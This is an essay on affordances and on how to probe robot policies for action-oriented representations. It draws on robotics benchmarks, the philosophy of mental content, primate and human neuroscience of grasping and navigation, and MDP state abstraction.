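A robot can still learn things from an object's properties that the object's category leaves out. For example, a robot that needs something to stand on should know whether a box is made of paper. Kemmeren, Burghouts and colleagues (2024), in *Which objects help me to act effectively?*, had an object detector search for a box of a particular material, such as paper, among eight images containing other boxes, and did the same for stools, benches and other objects. When the detector searched by category alone, the right object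 ranked about 70th on average. Searching by material as well brought the average rank below 9, and training the detector on materials brought it to 4.5.

An object's affordances can include uses it wasn't designed for. *Representation, Use, and Acquisition of Affordances in Cognitive Systems* (Langley, Sridharan and Meadows, 2018) gives the example of a hatchet, which, unlike a screwdriver, can drive a nail with the flat side of its head. A person can use the hatchet this way without thinking it is a hammer.

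The fourth distinction is between what a thing affords and what it appears to afford. Donald Norman introduced designers to Gibson's word in 1988, in the book now titled *The Design of Everyday Things*, and used it for the actions a person can readily see are possible. Norman later complained that designers said they had "added an affordance" to a screen when they had only drawn something that suggests an action. Gibson separated what a thing affords from how it looks. Crawling infants often refuse to cross a sheet of glass over a drop, although it would hold them, and adults walk into closed glass doors.

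Robots make such mistakes too. When LIBERO-PRO removed the bottle, the arm grasped at the air as if something there afforded grasping. In that run, a label for what the arm can do would be 0, and a label for what the policy treats as possible would be 1. Predicting the policy's behaviour requires the second label.

A mug that is too hot to hold is still a mug, its size hasn't changed, and its maker still meant it for drinking. But it affords a bare hand only a brief touch and a burn, not comfortable carrying. Gibson counted harmful possibilities as affordances too. For example, a metal object of middling size affords grasping, and if it carries a current it also affords an electric shock. A steel gripper may be able to hold the hot mug indefinitely. A policy that has only cameras may be unable to tell a hot mug from a cold one. If so, probing the policy won't reveal the difference in what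 the mugs afford, even though that difference is real.

Kemmeren and colleagues point out that a robot can turn a door handle only if it has the right kind of manipulator, and that people usually label affordance datasets from a human point of view. The label "can be turned" would be wrong for a robot with a suction gripper, since a suction cup can't wrap around a handle, even though the handle's category and function haven't changed. But if the handle is a lever, the robot might press it down from above, so the door could still afford opening. The label therefore has to name the action, such as turning or pressing, because "can be used" doesn't distinguish between them.

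### Actions, objects and effects

Sometimes even naming the action isn't enough to identify the right object. One dataset that Kemmeren and colleagues discuss labels both a surfboard and a bed as things to lie on, but only the surfboard works if the robot has to float on water. Roboticists often describe an affordance as a triple of action, object and effect, such as (lie on, surfboard, stay afloat). This is clearer than treating floating as a different affordance from lying down, which would mix the result into the name of the action.

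The triple doesn't mention the agent. Langley and colleagues restore it by treating an affordance as a relation between how an agent uses an object, how the object is built and what the agent is like. A sledgehammer affords hammering only to those strong enough to swing it. Putting these together, we can say that in situation $s$ the triple $(a, o, z)$ is an affordance for robot $e$ when

$$\Pr(z \mid s, e, a, o) \geq \tau,$$

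where $a$ is the action, $o$ the object, $z$ the effect and $\tau$ the success rate that we choose to require.

Khetarpal and colleagues gave a related definition in their 2020 theory of affordances for reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns from rewards. Each action $a$ comes with an "intent" $I_a(s)$, a probability distribution over the states that the action should lead to from state $s$. (This is a target for a single action and not an intention in the sense of a commitment.) Let $P(\cdot \mid s,a)$ be the distribution of states that the action really leads to, and let $d$ measure the distance between two distributions. The affordance set then contains only pairs for which the action comes close enough to its intent:

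$$\mathrm{AF} \subseteq \{(s,a) : d\big(I_a(s),\, P(\cdot \mid s,a)\big) \leq \varepsilon\}.$$

This definition doesn't mention objects or categories. It doesn't explicitly mention the body either, but the body affects $P$. If someone fits a narrower gripper, the same command leads to different states, and some pairs are no longer in the set. An agent that considers only the remaining pairs has fewer actions to plan over.

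A robot with a camera also has to work out where and how to act. Apicella, Xompero and Cavallaro (2025), in *Visual Affordances*, write the problem as a function

$$f(x, \mathcal{T}, e) \rightarrow \{a, o, S, P\},$$

which takes the image $x$, the task $\mathcal{T}$ and a description $e$ of the gripper, and returns an action $a$, an object $o$, the region $S$ of the object to act on and the pose $P$ of the gripper. (This $P$ has nothing to do with the probabilities above.) They warn that without the task or the gripper the question has too many answers to be of use in robotics.

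Their example of a cup shows how much the gripper matters. The cup is 5 centimetres across. One robot's gripper opens to 2.5 centimetres and the other's to 5.5. The narrow gripper can only pinch the cup's thin wall at the rim, while the wide one can also close around the body. Now suppose the cup has no handle and is full of coffee, and the robot has to lift it without putting a finger in the coffee. Both robots see the same scene:

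| Action and effect | Gripper opening 2.5 cm | Gripper opening 5.5 cm |
|---|---|---|
| Grip the rim and lift the cup | Possible | Possible |
| Grip the body and lift the cup | Impossible | Possible |
| Lift the cup and keep the fingers dry | Impossible | Possible |

An object probe would ideally output "cup" for both robots, and the cup would measure 5 centimetres for both, so neither result would show that the first robot can't do the job properly. The effect matters as well, because if we required only that the cup leave the table, the robot with the narrow gripper would pass, as π0.5 did when it lifted a full mug with a finger in the coffee.

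### Judging affordances for unfamiliar bodies

Comparing the size of a cup with that of a gripper takes one subtraction, but in most scenes, whether a robot can do something also depends on weight, material and what is in the way. Roboticists have begun to ask pretrained models for such judgements. Kemmeren and colleagues asked ChatGPT 3.5 what two robots could safely stand on, one 25 centimetres high and weighing 5 kilograms, the other twice as high and ten times as heavy. It classed a book and a wooden stool as safe for the small robot but not for the large one. But it also classed a metal box as unsafe for both robots and a plastic one as safe, so its answers varied with the robot's body but were not reliable.

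Jones, Hauert and Santos-Rodriguez (2026), in *Assessing VLM-Driven Semantic-Affordance Inference for Non-Humanoid Robot Morphologies*, ran a larger test with newer models (GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1, all current in September 2025). They described six cylindrical robots to the models, each 30 centimetres wide and 50 high and each with a different ability: scooping, pushing, lifting, cutting, picking or collecting. One description limited scooping to objects under a kilogram and no wider than 30 centimetres. They then showed the models real and generated images containing 100 kinds of object and had them list what the robot could do with each. For comparison, they also described a humanoid robot with the same capabilities as a person, and scored the models on whether it could push, pick or lift the objects.

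They scored the answers against human labels with

$$F_1 = \frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP + FP + FN},$$

where $TP$ counts the affordances that a model correctly found, $FP$ those it wrongly asserted and $FN$ those it missed. A perfect score is 1. For the humanoid, Claude scored 0.53, GPT 0.51 and Gemini 0.36. For the other robots, Gemini did best, with an average of 0.5. The models mostly erred by missing things a robot could do, and more rarely asserted things it couldn't. They did better with food, litter and sports equipment than with construction items.

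The exceptions are more informative than the averages, because in them the models seem to have responded to the word "lift" or "cut" and neglected the robot's body. One robot could lift only what it could get underneath, yet GPT and Claude said that it could lift things lying on the floor. Another could cut only paper, plastic and wood, yet the models said it could cut a screwdriver and a paint pot. The lifting result rests on little data, because the dataset contained only one object that the robot could lift, seen in eleven instances.

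The scores are low partly because of how the answers were marked. Models were right to say that the humanoid could throw a tennis ball, but throwing wasn't on the researchers' list, so a model that gave that answer instead of "push" lost marks. The humanoid was also described much more vaguely than the other robots, so comparing them can't separate the effect of the body from that of the wording. Nobody tested the actions, the special tools were imaginary, and the correct answers were human annotators' opinions of what such robots could do.

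Still, Jones and colleagues' results give some reason to expect that the vision-language part of a VLA starts with affordances for human hands. Training on a particular robot may change this, and some VLA designers add affordance labels to the training data for that purpose.

### Can a probe look for affordances?

It is somewhat odd to cite Gibson in support of reading a network's internal activity. Mace explains in *J. J. Gibson's Ecological Theory of Information Pickup* that Gibson believed no representations stand between a perceiver and the world. He thought the nervous system "resonates" to information in the light and doesn't compute anything from it. If that were also true of robot policies, a probe for represented affordances might seem to have nothing to find.

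Langley and colleagues answer by distinguishing the affordance, which is in the environment, from an agent's internal representation of it, which they study. The distinction is reasonable, but it doesn't show that any given network has such a representation. A better answer to the objection is that probing only requires some internal activity to vary with the labelled fact, and this would be true of a resonating system too. Gibson's followers could accept a successful probe for graspability and deny only that the network uses the activity as a premise for inferring what to do. Neuroscientists have looked for this kind of activity in brains without first settling the philosophical question.

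If, as Gibson's theory holds, the light already specifies what a thing affords, then the camera image largely does too, and a probe might recover graspability from almost any layer that receives the image. High accuracy would then show as little as it did when Jiang and colleagues recovered the object's name from the instruction tokens. The obvious control is to train the same probe on the raw image, or on the visual encoder alone, and measure how much the policy's later layers add. Changing a gripper that the camera can't see is a stronger test, because the affordance changes while the image stays the same.

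Another problem is that an object has too many affordances to list. Gibson listed half a dozen uses for a stone and could have added more, and a milk carton affords throwing, crushing, stacking and propping a door open. Categories are open-ended too, as Bau and colleagues found with concepts missing from Broden, but most objects have only a few common names. In Jones and colleagues' tennis ball example, a model and an annotator picked different affordances from the many possible ones.

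Knowing the task shortens the list of affordances to label. Apicella and colleagues say that only one action, one region and one pose remain once the task is fixed. That is too strict for studying a policy, which may represent the wrong action, but the task is still a good guide to what to label. When Jones and colleagues added a very simple task description for the non-humanoid robots, the average score on their real images rose by between 0.03 and 0.1. For an arm that has to put milk in a basket, it makes sense to label whether the gripper can close around the carton, whether anything blocks the way and whether the carton will fit into the basket. Affordances unrelated to the task, such as whether the carton could hold a door open, don't need labels. The ketchup should get the same labels as the milk, since otherwise the probe could succeed by recognising the carton.

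These labels can be graded. Franchak and Adolph (2014) favour treating affordances as probabilities, and complain that researchers define the limit of an affordance in very different ways, some of them as the most extreme case in which a person succeeds. Langley and colleagues likewise treat affordances as matters of degree. In a simulator, a researcher can easily produce a graded label by having the arm attempt the same grasp twenty times from slightly different starting positions and using the share of successes. The label then also depends on what controls the arm. If the policy under study makes the attempts, a low score may only mean that the policy controls the arm poorly, and a better controller with the same gripper might succeed every time.

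## Perception organised for action

Biologists had to choose labels for the activity of single nerve cells long before anyone probed a robot policy. In the best-known case, *What the Frog's Eye Tells the Frog's Brain*, Lettvin, Maturana and colleagues (1959) recorded from single fibres of a frog's optic nerve, which connects the eye to the brain. They used magnets to move objects over the inner surface of an aluminium hemisphere, about 35 centimetres across, placed in front of the frog's eye.

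Earlier researchers had mostly tested the frog's optic nerve fibres with small spots of light. Lettvin and colleagues also used things that a frog would eat or flee from, and they explained the choice with an analogy. Suppose a man watches the clouds and reports them in code to a weather station. If his code has words only for kinds of cloud, nobody can decipher it by showing him flashes of light. A researcher who probes a robot policy with the wrong concepts has the same problem.

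The researchers found four main kinds of fibre in the frog's optic nerve, which responded to sharp contrasts, moving edges, dimming, and small dark objects with curved outlines. A fibre of this last kind responded when an object no more than three degrees wide moved into view, and it kept responding if the object stopped there. It did not respond to a large dark square that came in edge first, but it responded well when a corner came in first. It did not respond when the researchers waved a colour photograph of grass and flowers in front of the frog. It responded strongly when they moved a fly-sized object across the photograph, but not when they fixed the object to the photograph and moved both together. The researchers were tempted to call these fibres "bug perceivers".

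A frog will jump at almost any small thing that moves like an insect, including a dangled piece of meat, but it will starve surrounded by food that doesn't move. Around a pond, many of the small dark things that move are flies, and flies are food. The fibre's activity therefore fits the labels "fly", "small dark moving thing" and "food". Philosophers have argued for decades about which of these it represents, a problem they call the indeterminacy of content.

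The same problem arises in labelling a feature in a robot policy. Suppose a sparse autoencoder finds a feature that is active whenever the milk carton is on the table. The feature may represent milk, a pale upright box, something at the centre of the table or the thing that goes in the basket. These coincide in the standard scenes, so recording more runs there won't show which label is right. If the feature stays active when a pale box of soap replaces the carton, "milk" looks like the wrong label. But the feature may still represent milk, and the policy may have mistaken the soap for it. Both descriptions fit the same activity and movements, so we can't tell from recordings alone whether the policy has made an error.

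### What the frog's detector represents

Many philosophers have tried to settle the question by appealing to functions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* describes theories in which the content of a mental state depends at least partly on functions, such as those of the systems that use it. A heart that has stopped still has the function of pumping blood. Likewise, a detector could have the function of responding to flies even when a pellet sets it off, so its response to the pellet can count as an error. The theories disagree about which function the content depends on.

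Fred Dretske held that a state represents whatever it has the function of indicating. In his 1986 essay "Misrepresentation", he granted that this does not settle what a state represents in simple cases. If an animal has only one way of detecting flies, nothing favours reading its state as "fly" over "small dark moving thing". If it can detect them by sight, smell and sound, and can learn new signs of them, the fly is what all these signs have in common.

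Karen Neander preferred "small dark moving thing". Collier summarises her 2017 theory in *Seeing Past Causes* as the view that a non-conceptual state has the content F if and only if it has the function of being caused by F. The fly's size and movement affect the frog's retina, but its food value doesn't. On this view, a frog that snaps at a pellet has seen correctly but fails to get a meal. Collier compares this with a theory on which the state has the function of varying together with F. A probe's accuracy measures only how well activity varies with a label. To find out what causes the activity, a researcher has to change one property, such as the carton's colour, and keep the rest of the scene the same.

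Ruth Millikan looked instead at the systems that use the signal. When the frog's detector fires, its tongue shoots out and its stomach digests the catch. This sequence helped the frog's ancestors survive only when the thing they caught was food, so Millikan concluded that the signal means "frog food". The signal is therefore false when a pellet triggers it, even if the pellet is small and dark.

Dragonflies raise the same question. *Beyond Black Dots and Nutritious Things* describes dragonfly neurons that fire only when a target one or two degrees across moves in a particular direction. Their firing steers the dragonfly onto a path that catches the prey 95 percent of the time. Because the dragonfly fails so rarely, "prey" and "small moving target" are almost always both accurate descriptions of what the neurons respond to.

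The choice between Neander's and Millikan's answers makes a practical difference in CoinRun, the game in which the figure ran past the coin to the end of the level. Training rewarded the network only for touching the coin, so Millikan's approach suggests "coin" as the label for whatever state drove the figure to the right. That label fits the training history but predicts the behaviour badly once the coin has moved. Neander's approach, which labels the state by what triggers it, would predict the behaviour better. Millikan's label is still useful for describing the network's behaviour as a mistake, because running to the end of the level is a failure only if the goal was to reach the coin.

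Millikan's approach is harder to apply to a VLA that learns from demonstrations. Training rewards the VLA only for producing movements like the demonstrator's, not for getting the milk into the basket. Taken literally, the approach seems to give "where the demonstrator's hand went" as the content, even if every demonstrator was fetching milk.

### Describing and directing at once

The frog's signal describes the world and also sends the tongue to a particular spot. In *Pushmi-Pullyu Representations*, Millikan (1995) named such states after the two-headed animal in the Doctor Dolittle stories. A pushmi-pullyu representation both describes how things are and directs what to do. One of Millikan's examples is the bee's dance, which indicates where the nectar is and sends other bees there. Another is "The meeting is adjourned", as said by the chair. A purely descriptive state can guide behaviour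 only after the system combines it with a goal through practical inference, whereas a pushmi-pullyu state can guide behaviour directly.

Millikan thought human intentions are probably pushmi-pullyu representations, since an intention directs a person's actions and also describes the person's future, which makes it possible to plan around that future. If that is right, a probe for a robot's intention should target a state that both predicts what the robot will do and helps cause it.

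The idea of a pushmi-pullyu representation risks covering too much, because almost any state that depends on the scene and affects movement could count as both describing and directing. Millikan's contrast with practical inference suggests a limit. If another part of the network can use the description without the direction, for instance to answer a question about where the milk is, then the two are separable and the state isn't a pushmi-pullyu representation.

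Andy Clark developed a similar idea in *Being There* (1997). He described action-oriented representations, internal states that describe the world in terms suited to guiding action. One of his examples is a robot built by Maja Matarić, which stored each landmark as a combination of the robot's motion and sensor readings. Because its record of a corridor included how it moved there, the robot could steer by its map without a separate process to translate places into movements.

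These philosophers weren't writing about probes for robot policies, but their accounts suggest different things to look for in the milk case:

| Account | What a probe should find |
|---|---|
| Dretske on indication | A state that tracks the milk through several different signs of it |
| Neander on causes | A state that tracks the visible features that trigger it, including on a decoy |
| Millikan on use | A state whose best label depends on how later layers use it, so that a decoy produces an error |
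| Millikan's pushmi-pullyu states | One state that predicts both the carton's position and the coming movement, and can't be split into two |
| Clark's action-oriented states | A state that describes the carton relative to the arm and what the arm can do |

Unlike the last two, an ordinary object category would stay the same when the arm moved or the task changed, and other parts of the network could use it for other purposes.

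### A patient who could grasp what she couldn't recognise

Brain studies give some idea of which of these states occur in animals. In primates, visual signals spread from the back of the brain along two main routes. The ventral stream runs along the underside to the temporal lobe, and the dorsal stream runs upwards to the parietal lobe. In 1992, Melvyn Goodale and David Milner proposed that the ventral stream supports recognition and conscious perception, while the dorsal stream guides movement.

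Their best evidence came from DF, a patient whose ventral stream was damaged on both sides by carbon monoxide poisoning. She could see colours and textures but could hardly recognise shapes. In one experiment, she faced a slot that the researchers could set at different angles. She did badly when asked to hold a card at the slot's angle, but when asked to post the card through it, she turned her hand correctly on the way. Another experiment used flat blocks of equal area, from a square with 5-centimetre sides to a rectangle of 2.5 by 10 centimetres. DF couldn't reliably tell the blocks apart or show their widths with her finger and thumb. Yet when she reached for a block, her grip opened wider for the wider ones. This ability disappeared if she had to wait two seconds after the block went out of sight.

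DF's damage is closer to a steering experiment than to a probe, because it shows how behaviour changes when part of the system stops working. She could still fit her hand to an object's shape but couldn't identify the object. When she didn't recognise a tool, she could pick it up neatly by the wrong end, a mistake that recognition would have prevented. A robot that lifts a full mug with a finger in the coffee makes a similar mistake, although the cause may be different.

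Later researchers disputed how cleanly the two streams divide. In 2012, Thomas Schenk reported that DF's grip no longer matched the objects' sizes when she had nothing to touch at the end of her reach, which suggested she had been using touch to correct it. Robert Whitwell, Milner, Goodale and colleagues replied in 2014 that her grip still followed the visible width when the object she touched was always the same size. Even if they are right, DF is one patient, and her damage wasn't confined to the ventral stream.

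In *Limb apraxia and the "affordance competition hypothesis"*, Rounis and Humphreys (2015) cite a broader complaint that the two-stream theory doesn't explain how the streams combine to produce behaviour in real time. They also mention evidence of direct anatomical connections between the parietal and temporal lobes. A person who wants a drink has to recognise the mug and fit a hand around it, so the streams must exchange information at some point.

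### Grasping neurons and competing actions

Researchers have studied the dorsal side of this process in more detail in monkeys. In the 1990s, Akira Murata and colleagues recorded from the anterior intraparietal area, in the parietal lobe, and a premotor area called F5 while monkeys looked at or grasped simple solids such as a ring, a cube and a cone. Some neurons responded to particular shapes even when the monkey only had to look. In F5, many of these neurons responded most strongly to objects that the monkey grasped with a particular grip, and were also active when it used that grip. A label such as "can be held with this grip" would fit these F5 neurons better than the name of a shape.

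Rounis and Humphreys describe a model of grasping that Fagg and Arbib built on findings like these. The parietal area extracts the features of an object that matter for grasping it, and the premotor area holds a set of possible grasps. Signals about the task, the instruction and recent grasps narrow the set. Sensory cues can trigger a grasp in this model without the ventral stream first recognising the object.

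Other neurons seem to represent outcomes. In a 2008 experiment by Maria Alessandra Umiltà and colleagues, monkeys learned to pick up food with ordinary pliers, which close when the hand closes, and with reversed pliers, which close when the hand opens. Neurons in F5 were active at the same stage of taking the food with both tools, although the fingers moved in opposite directions. In 2005, Leonardo Fogassi and colleagues reported that many parietal neurons responded differently to similar grasps depending on whether the monkey was about to eat the food or put it in a container. These neurons come closer to representing a goal than a state that represents graspability does, because their activity varies with what the monkey is trying to achieve.

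A scene usually offers several actions, so the brain also has to choose among them. In 2005, Paul Cisek and John Kalaska showed monkeys two coloured targets in different directions, and later a colour cue indicating the correct one. Premotor neurons tuned to each direction were active before the cue. After it, activity for the chosen direction grew and activity for the other fell. In 2007, Cisek generalised this into the affordance competition hypothesis, which proposes that the brain prepares several possible actions in parallel and that they compete until one wins.

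In Cisek's model, groups of neurons for different movements inhibit each other, and signals about rewards, rules and goals bias the competition. Rounis and Humphreys explain that a decision based on a visible feature may appear first in the parietal lobe, while one based on an abstract rule may appear first in frontal areas and spread backwards. If a robot policy worked similarly, a probe for movements might detect both "reach for the milk" and "reach for the ketchup" before the arm moved. The probe would have to measure their relative strength and how it changed over time to identify the goal.

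Patients with brain damage sometimes fail to control this competition. Riddoch and colleagues asked one such patient to pick up a cup with the hand on the same side as the cup. When the cup was on her left with its handle pointing right, she tended to grab it with her right hand. She did this less often when the cup was upside down, even though the handle was in the same place. Evidently the cup's familiar orientation influenced her choice of hand, as well as the geometry of the handle.

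Humphreys and colleagues gave patients unusual instructions such as "put the saucer on the cup". The patients could repeat the instruction but mistakenly put the cup on the saucer. The VLAs that Jiang and colleagues tested failed in a similar way. Probes could recover the requested object from the network, but the arm reached for the usual one. The patients' errors show that this kind of failure isn't peculiar to VLAs and can occur even when the instruction is understood well enough to repeat, but they don't show that the mechanism is the same.

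A study of healthy people gives mixed support for the hypothesis. In *Computational mechanism underlying switching of motor actions*, Zhong, Pouratian and Christopoulos (2025) had people use a joystick to reach for one target or choose between two with different rewards. In some blocks, a third of the trials required them to stop, and in others a third required them to switch targets. People took longer to start when they had to choose, as expected if two plans compete. They also started later when they might have to stop, but not when they might have to switch. This suggests that people prepare to switch by letting plans compete rather than by holding back the first plan in advance.

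The results were less clear once people had started to move. They were slower to switch to a second target that had been visible from the beginning than to one that appeared only at the switch. Zhong and colleagues took this as a sign that a separate pause mechanism stops the first movement when the new target is unexpected. Competition within a single circuit may therefore better explain how people plan a reach than how they change one.

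### Ways through a room

Affordances for walking are easier to study in people, because researchers can show pictures of rooms to someone lying in a brain scanner. *Human Navigation* (Patai and Spiers, 2017) describes a 2017 study in which Michael Bonner and Russell Epstein did this. The first experiment used artificial rooms with three visible walls and up to three doors. In the control pictures, paintings covered some of the exits, so the rooms looked about as complex but offered fewer ways out. The participants did a task unrelated to walking.

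Bonner and Epstein compared the pictures using representational similarity analysis. Let $r_i$ be the pattern of activity in a brain region when a person sees picture $i$. For each pair of pictures, the researcher calculates how different the patterns are, for example

$$D^{\text{brain}}_{ij} = 1 - \mathrm{corr}(r_i, r_j),$$

and separately how different the available paths are, $D^{\text{path}}_{ij}$. If the two sets of differences correlate across all pairs, the region's activity is more similar for rooms with similar ways out. Like a probe, this method can't show that the brain uses the information.

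In the artificial rooms, the effect appeared only in the occipital place area, a region towards the back of the brain that responds more to scenes than to objects. Its overall activity also rose with the number of doors but not paintings. The second experiment used 50 photographs of real rooms, which give 1,225 pairs. Bonner and Epstein (2018) recount in *Computational mechanisms underlying cortical responses to the affordance properties of visual scenes* that other people had drawn the paths they would take through each room, and the researchers turned these into distributions over directions. The occipital place area again showed the strongest effect, while early visual cortex showed none. The people in the scanner were only watching for bathrooms, so the effect didn't depend on their planning a route.

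*Representation of navigational affordances and ego-motion in the occipital place area* (Kamps, Chen and colleagues, 2025) extended the result to moving scenes. Sixteen people watched short clips of walking through rooms with a doorway on the left, the right or both sides. Responses in the occipital place area depended on where the doorways were, which way the viewer was moving and whether a turn led towards or away from a doorway. They were stronger for doorways and movement on the opposite side of the visual field, which suggests that the region represents directions relative to the observer, as an action-oriented state should.

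A preference for going one way can also affect this activity. In *Representation of goal-modulated navigational affordances in the human brain*, 16 people explored virtual environments in which the researchers biased them to turn left at some intersections and right at others. Later, in the scanner, they saw pictures of the intersections, all of which showed paths in both directions. A classifier could still use activity in the occipital place area to identify which way they had learned to turn. But because both paths were available, the difference may reflect a learned habit or a remembered goal rather than the actions the scene allowed.

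A system can represent the paths through a scene without having learned to move. Bonner and Epstein (2018) showed the same 50 photographs to an image network trained only to name kinds of scene, such as "kitchen". Information about the paths built up through its five convolutional layers and declined in the last three, which are closer to the category labels. The fifth layer accounted for more than half of what the path model explained in the occipital place area. So a probe might find "there is a way out on the left" in a network that was never trained to act. Finding the same information in a VLA's visual encoder is therefore no evidence that the policy organises its perception for action.

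### More actions and smaller effects

Brains and image networks resemble each other less for a wider range of actions. In *Humans and CNNs see differently*, Bartnik and Groen (2023) collected 231 photographs of indoor and outdoor scenes and asked people online about the possible actions, objects, materials and other properties in them. Ratings of possible actions had an average correlation of 0.3 with ratings of the other properties, which had an average correlation of 0.61 with one another. When 12 people viewed 90 of the photographs in a scanner, possible actions matched activity in all three of the brain's scene regions better than any other property.

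The full study, *Representation of locomotive action affordances in human behavior, brains, and deep neural networks* (2025), covered six ways of moving, including walking, swimming and climbing. Bartnik, Groen and colleagues found that the brain's scene regions represent these affordances independently of objects, surface materials and scene category, whatever task people did in the scanner. Networks trained to recognise objects or scenes matched the affordances less well than the objects. Training networks on affordance labels brought them closer to people's judgements, but no network fully captured those judgements.

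This doesn't contradict Bonner and Epstein, who studied only paths through indoor rooms. A network can probably find a doorway from edges and surfaces, but it needs more than those to see that a river affords swimming. Neither group varied what the observers could do. Comparing swimmers with people who can't swim would better test whether the brain activity represents what water affords that person or how people in general use it.

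Experiments with briefly shown scenes also bear on Gibson's claim that animals perceive affordances without first classifying what they see. *Navigational affordances emerge stably with brief stimulus exposure* reports earlier findings that people can judge with 75 percent accuracy whether a scene is navigable after seeing it for about 34 milliseconds, while naming the basic kind of scene takes 50 to 100 milliseconds. People may know that they could walk through a place before they know that it's a forest, or judging navigability may just need less visual detail.

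Eperon, Doeller and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern for actions that involve no walking or grasping. In *Action information is integrated into entorhinal representations of conceptual space*, they taught people a game in which each number allowed two arithmetic operations. One number might allow adding 1 or 2, the next subtracting 1 or 2, and others adding or subtracting 2. The operations repeated in a pattern along the number line, so people could work out the operations for numbers they hadn't seen, which they did with 88.8 percent accuracy.

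Numbers that allowed the same operations produced similar activity in the right entorhinal cortex ($t(56)=2.13$, $p=0.019$), but not the left ($p=0.69$). This region is important for memory and navigation. The result held after controlling for how far apart the numbers were in the game. With 57 people, this $t$ value corresponds to a small average effect of about 0.28 standard deviations. "Affordance" here also means a permitted operation, which need not involve movement, so the result supports organising states by what one can do next but provides little evidence about hands or grippers.

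Thornton and Tamir (2024), in *Neural representations of situations and mental states*, tested a related idea with ordinary situations, such as being in an elevator, where people are likely to wait and unlikely to bathe. They estimated a pattern of brain activity $p_a$ for each action and tried to rebuild the pattern for a situation $s$ as

$$\hat{p}_s = \sum_a w_{sa}\,p_a,$$

where $w_{sa}$ depends on how often people judged the action to occur in that situation. In 28 people, the rebuilt patterns matched the correct situations better than the wrong ones, but the average difference in correlation was only 0.0017. It was consistent enough across people to be statistically significant, yet it would be an exaggeration to say on this basis that the brain's representation of an elevator is a list of things to do there.

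Even some well-known effects of affordances on behaviour are uncertain. Tucker and Ellis asked people to press a button with one hand to report whether an object was upright or upside down. People were faster when the object's handle was on the same side as the hand they had to use, and many researchers concluded that seeing a handle automatically prepares a grasp. *The roles of motion, gesture, and embodied action in the processing of mathematical concepts* notes that later findings have challenged this conclusion.

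### Categories in the same brain

The ventral stream represents what things are. In *Investigating action topography in visual cortex and deep artificial neural networks*, Cortinovis, Truong and colleagues (2025) showed people pictures of body parts and objects that differed in how closely they relate to action. In the left lateral part of visual cortex, they found a gradient that peaked where responses to body parts met responses to objects with strong action properties. In the ventral part, shape and whether something was animate mattered more.

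*Comparison of deep neural networks to spatio-temporal cortical dynamics of human visual object recognition reveals hierarchical correspondence* compared brain activity with a network trained to categorise objects and found matching hierarchies in both the ventral and dorsal streams. This suggests that the parietal lobe also helps categorise objects. An untrained network of the same design resembled the brain to some extent, but successive layers matched successive brain areas only with training. A network's resemblance to a brain region is therefore weak evidence of the region's function.

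The ventral stream also carries information about action. For *Behaviorally-relevant features of observed actions dominate cortical representational geometry in natural vision* (2026), Han, Chauhan and colleagues scanned 23 people watching 90 short clips of everyday actions. Seventeen of them later arranged the clips by similarity on several criteria, including the objects shown and how the actions were directed at objects and goals. Judgements about goals matched activity in ventral temporal cortex better than judgements about objects did, although researchers usually associate this region with faces and objects.

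That comparison favoured goals in two ways. People judged the goals after watching the videos used to record brain activity, but judged the objects from still frames. In the scanner, they also had to choose which of two words better described the action they had just seen, which would have drawn their attention to the action. Watching someone else act also differs from seeing what one could do oneself. The study is good evidence that ventral cortex represents more than categories, but weaker evidence that goals matter more there in general.

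The brain may also separate what a movement looks like from what it achieves. Wurm and Erigüç (2025) tested this in *Decoding the physics of observed actions in the human brain*, using videos of actions such as breaking a stick and squashing a bottle, and simplified displays that kept only the body's movement or only the effect. The anterior inferior parietal lobe represented effects across these displays, while the superior parietal lobe was more sensitive to body movements. A researcher who used "breaking" as a label for both the movement and its effect would miss this difference.

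These studies leave little doubt that brains use both object categories and action-oriented representations. DF could match her grip to the size of a block without recognising it, but recognising a tool helps people pick it up by the right end, remember where they left it and talk about it. The two kinds of representation occur in overlapping brain regions, as we might expect if most everyday actions need both.

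### From brains to trained policies

A robot policy and a brain both have to turn images into movements, so researchers can reasonably look for action-oriented states in a policy. Whether the policy has them depends on what it needed to learn in training. A brain benefits from representing objects relative to what the body can currently do, because children's hands grow and tools change people's reach. A VLA doesn't get this benefit if it sees the same gripper in every demonstration.

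Categories may also play a different role in a policy than in people. People use them to talk, remember and plan, while a VLA that only outputs movements has fewer uses for them. Any categories it has may just be left over from the pretraining of its vision-language part. The division between the vision-language part and the action expert resembles the one between the ventral and dorsal streams, but this is not evidence that the corresponding parts represent similar things.

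The presence of movement information in part of a network is a particularly poor guide to what that part is for. *The spatial and temporal structure of neural activity across the fly brain* reports that signals about walking reach virtually all neurons in the fly's brain. It also mentions artificial agents in which the activity of units that help to estimate value correlates with the agent's behaviour. So even if a probe can predict the arm's movement from a layer, that layer needn't represent the world in terms of action.

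The brain studies are most useful for deciding what to test. They are a good reason to label possible grasps for both the milk and the ketchup, since a policy might prepare more than one, and to label outcomes separately from the movements that produce them. They also suggest changing the gripper or tool while keeping the goal fixed, as the reversed-pliers experiment did with monkeys. Suppose the same state in the policy appeared with both tools whenever the arm was about to take the milk, and changing that state made the arm take something else. Then "take the milk" would be a much better label for the state than any description of the fingers.

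## The distinctions a policy needs in order to act

Brains and robot policies develop in very different ways, but both have to tell some situations apart in order to act well. The task alone determines which ones, so we can work them out without looking inside either system. Researchers usually describe the task as a Markov decision process (MDP). It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probability $P(s'\mid s,a)$ that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$, a reward $R(s,a)$ and a discount factor $\gamma$ that makes later rewards count for less. The action value

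$$Q^*(s,a) = R(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s'\mid s,a)\,\max_{a'} Q^*(s',a')$$

is the total reward an agent can expect if it takes action $a$ now and acts optimally from then on. The best action in a state is the one with the highest value.

A state abstraction $\phi$ sorts states into groups, and an agent that receives only $\phi(s)$ can't tell the members of a group apart. In 2006, Lihong Li, Thomas Walsh and Michael Littman arranged earlier proposals into a ladder of five abstractions, which Walsh, Li and Littman restate in *Transferring State Abstractions Between MDPs*. Three of the rungs matter most here, from the finest to the coarsest:

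| Abstraction | Two states can share a group only if |
|---|---|
| Bisimulation | Every action earns the same reward in both and has the same chance of leading to each group |
| Equal action values | $Q^*(s_1,a) = Q^*(s_2,a)$ for every action $a$ |
| Equal best action | The same action is best in both |

One of the remaining two preserves the value of every action under every policy, and the other preserves the best action and its value. If a mug's colour affects neither the rewards nor what happens next, all five allow a red mug and a blue mug to be grouped together.

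### Three vessels and two grasps

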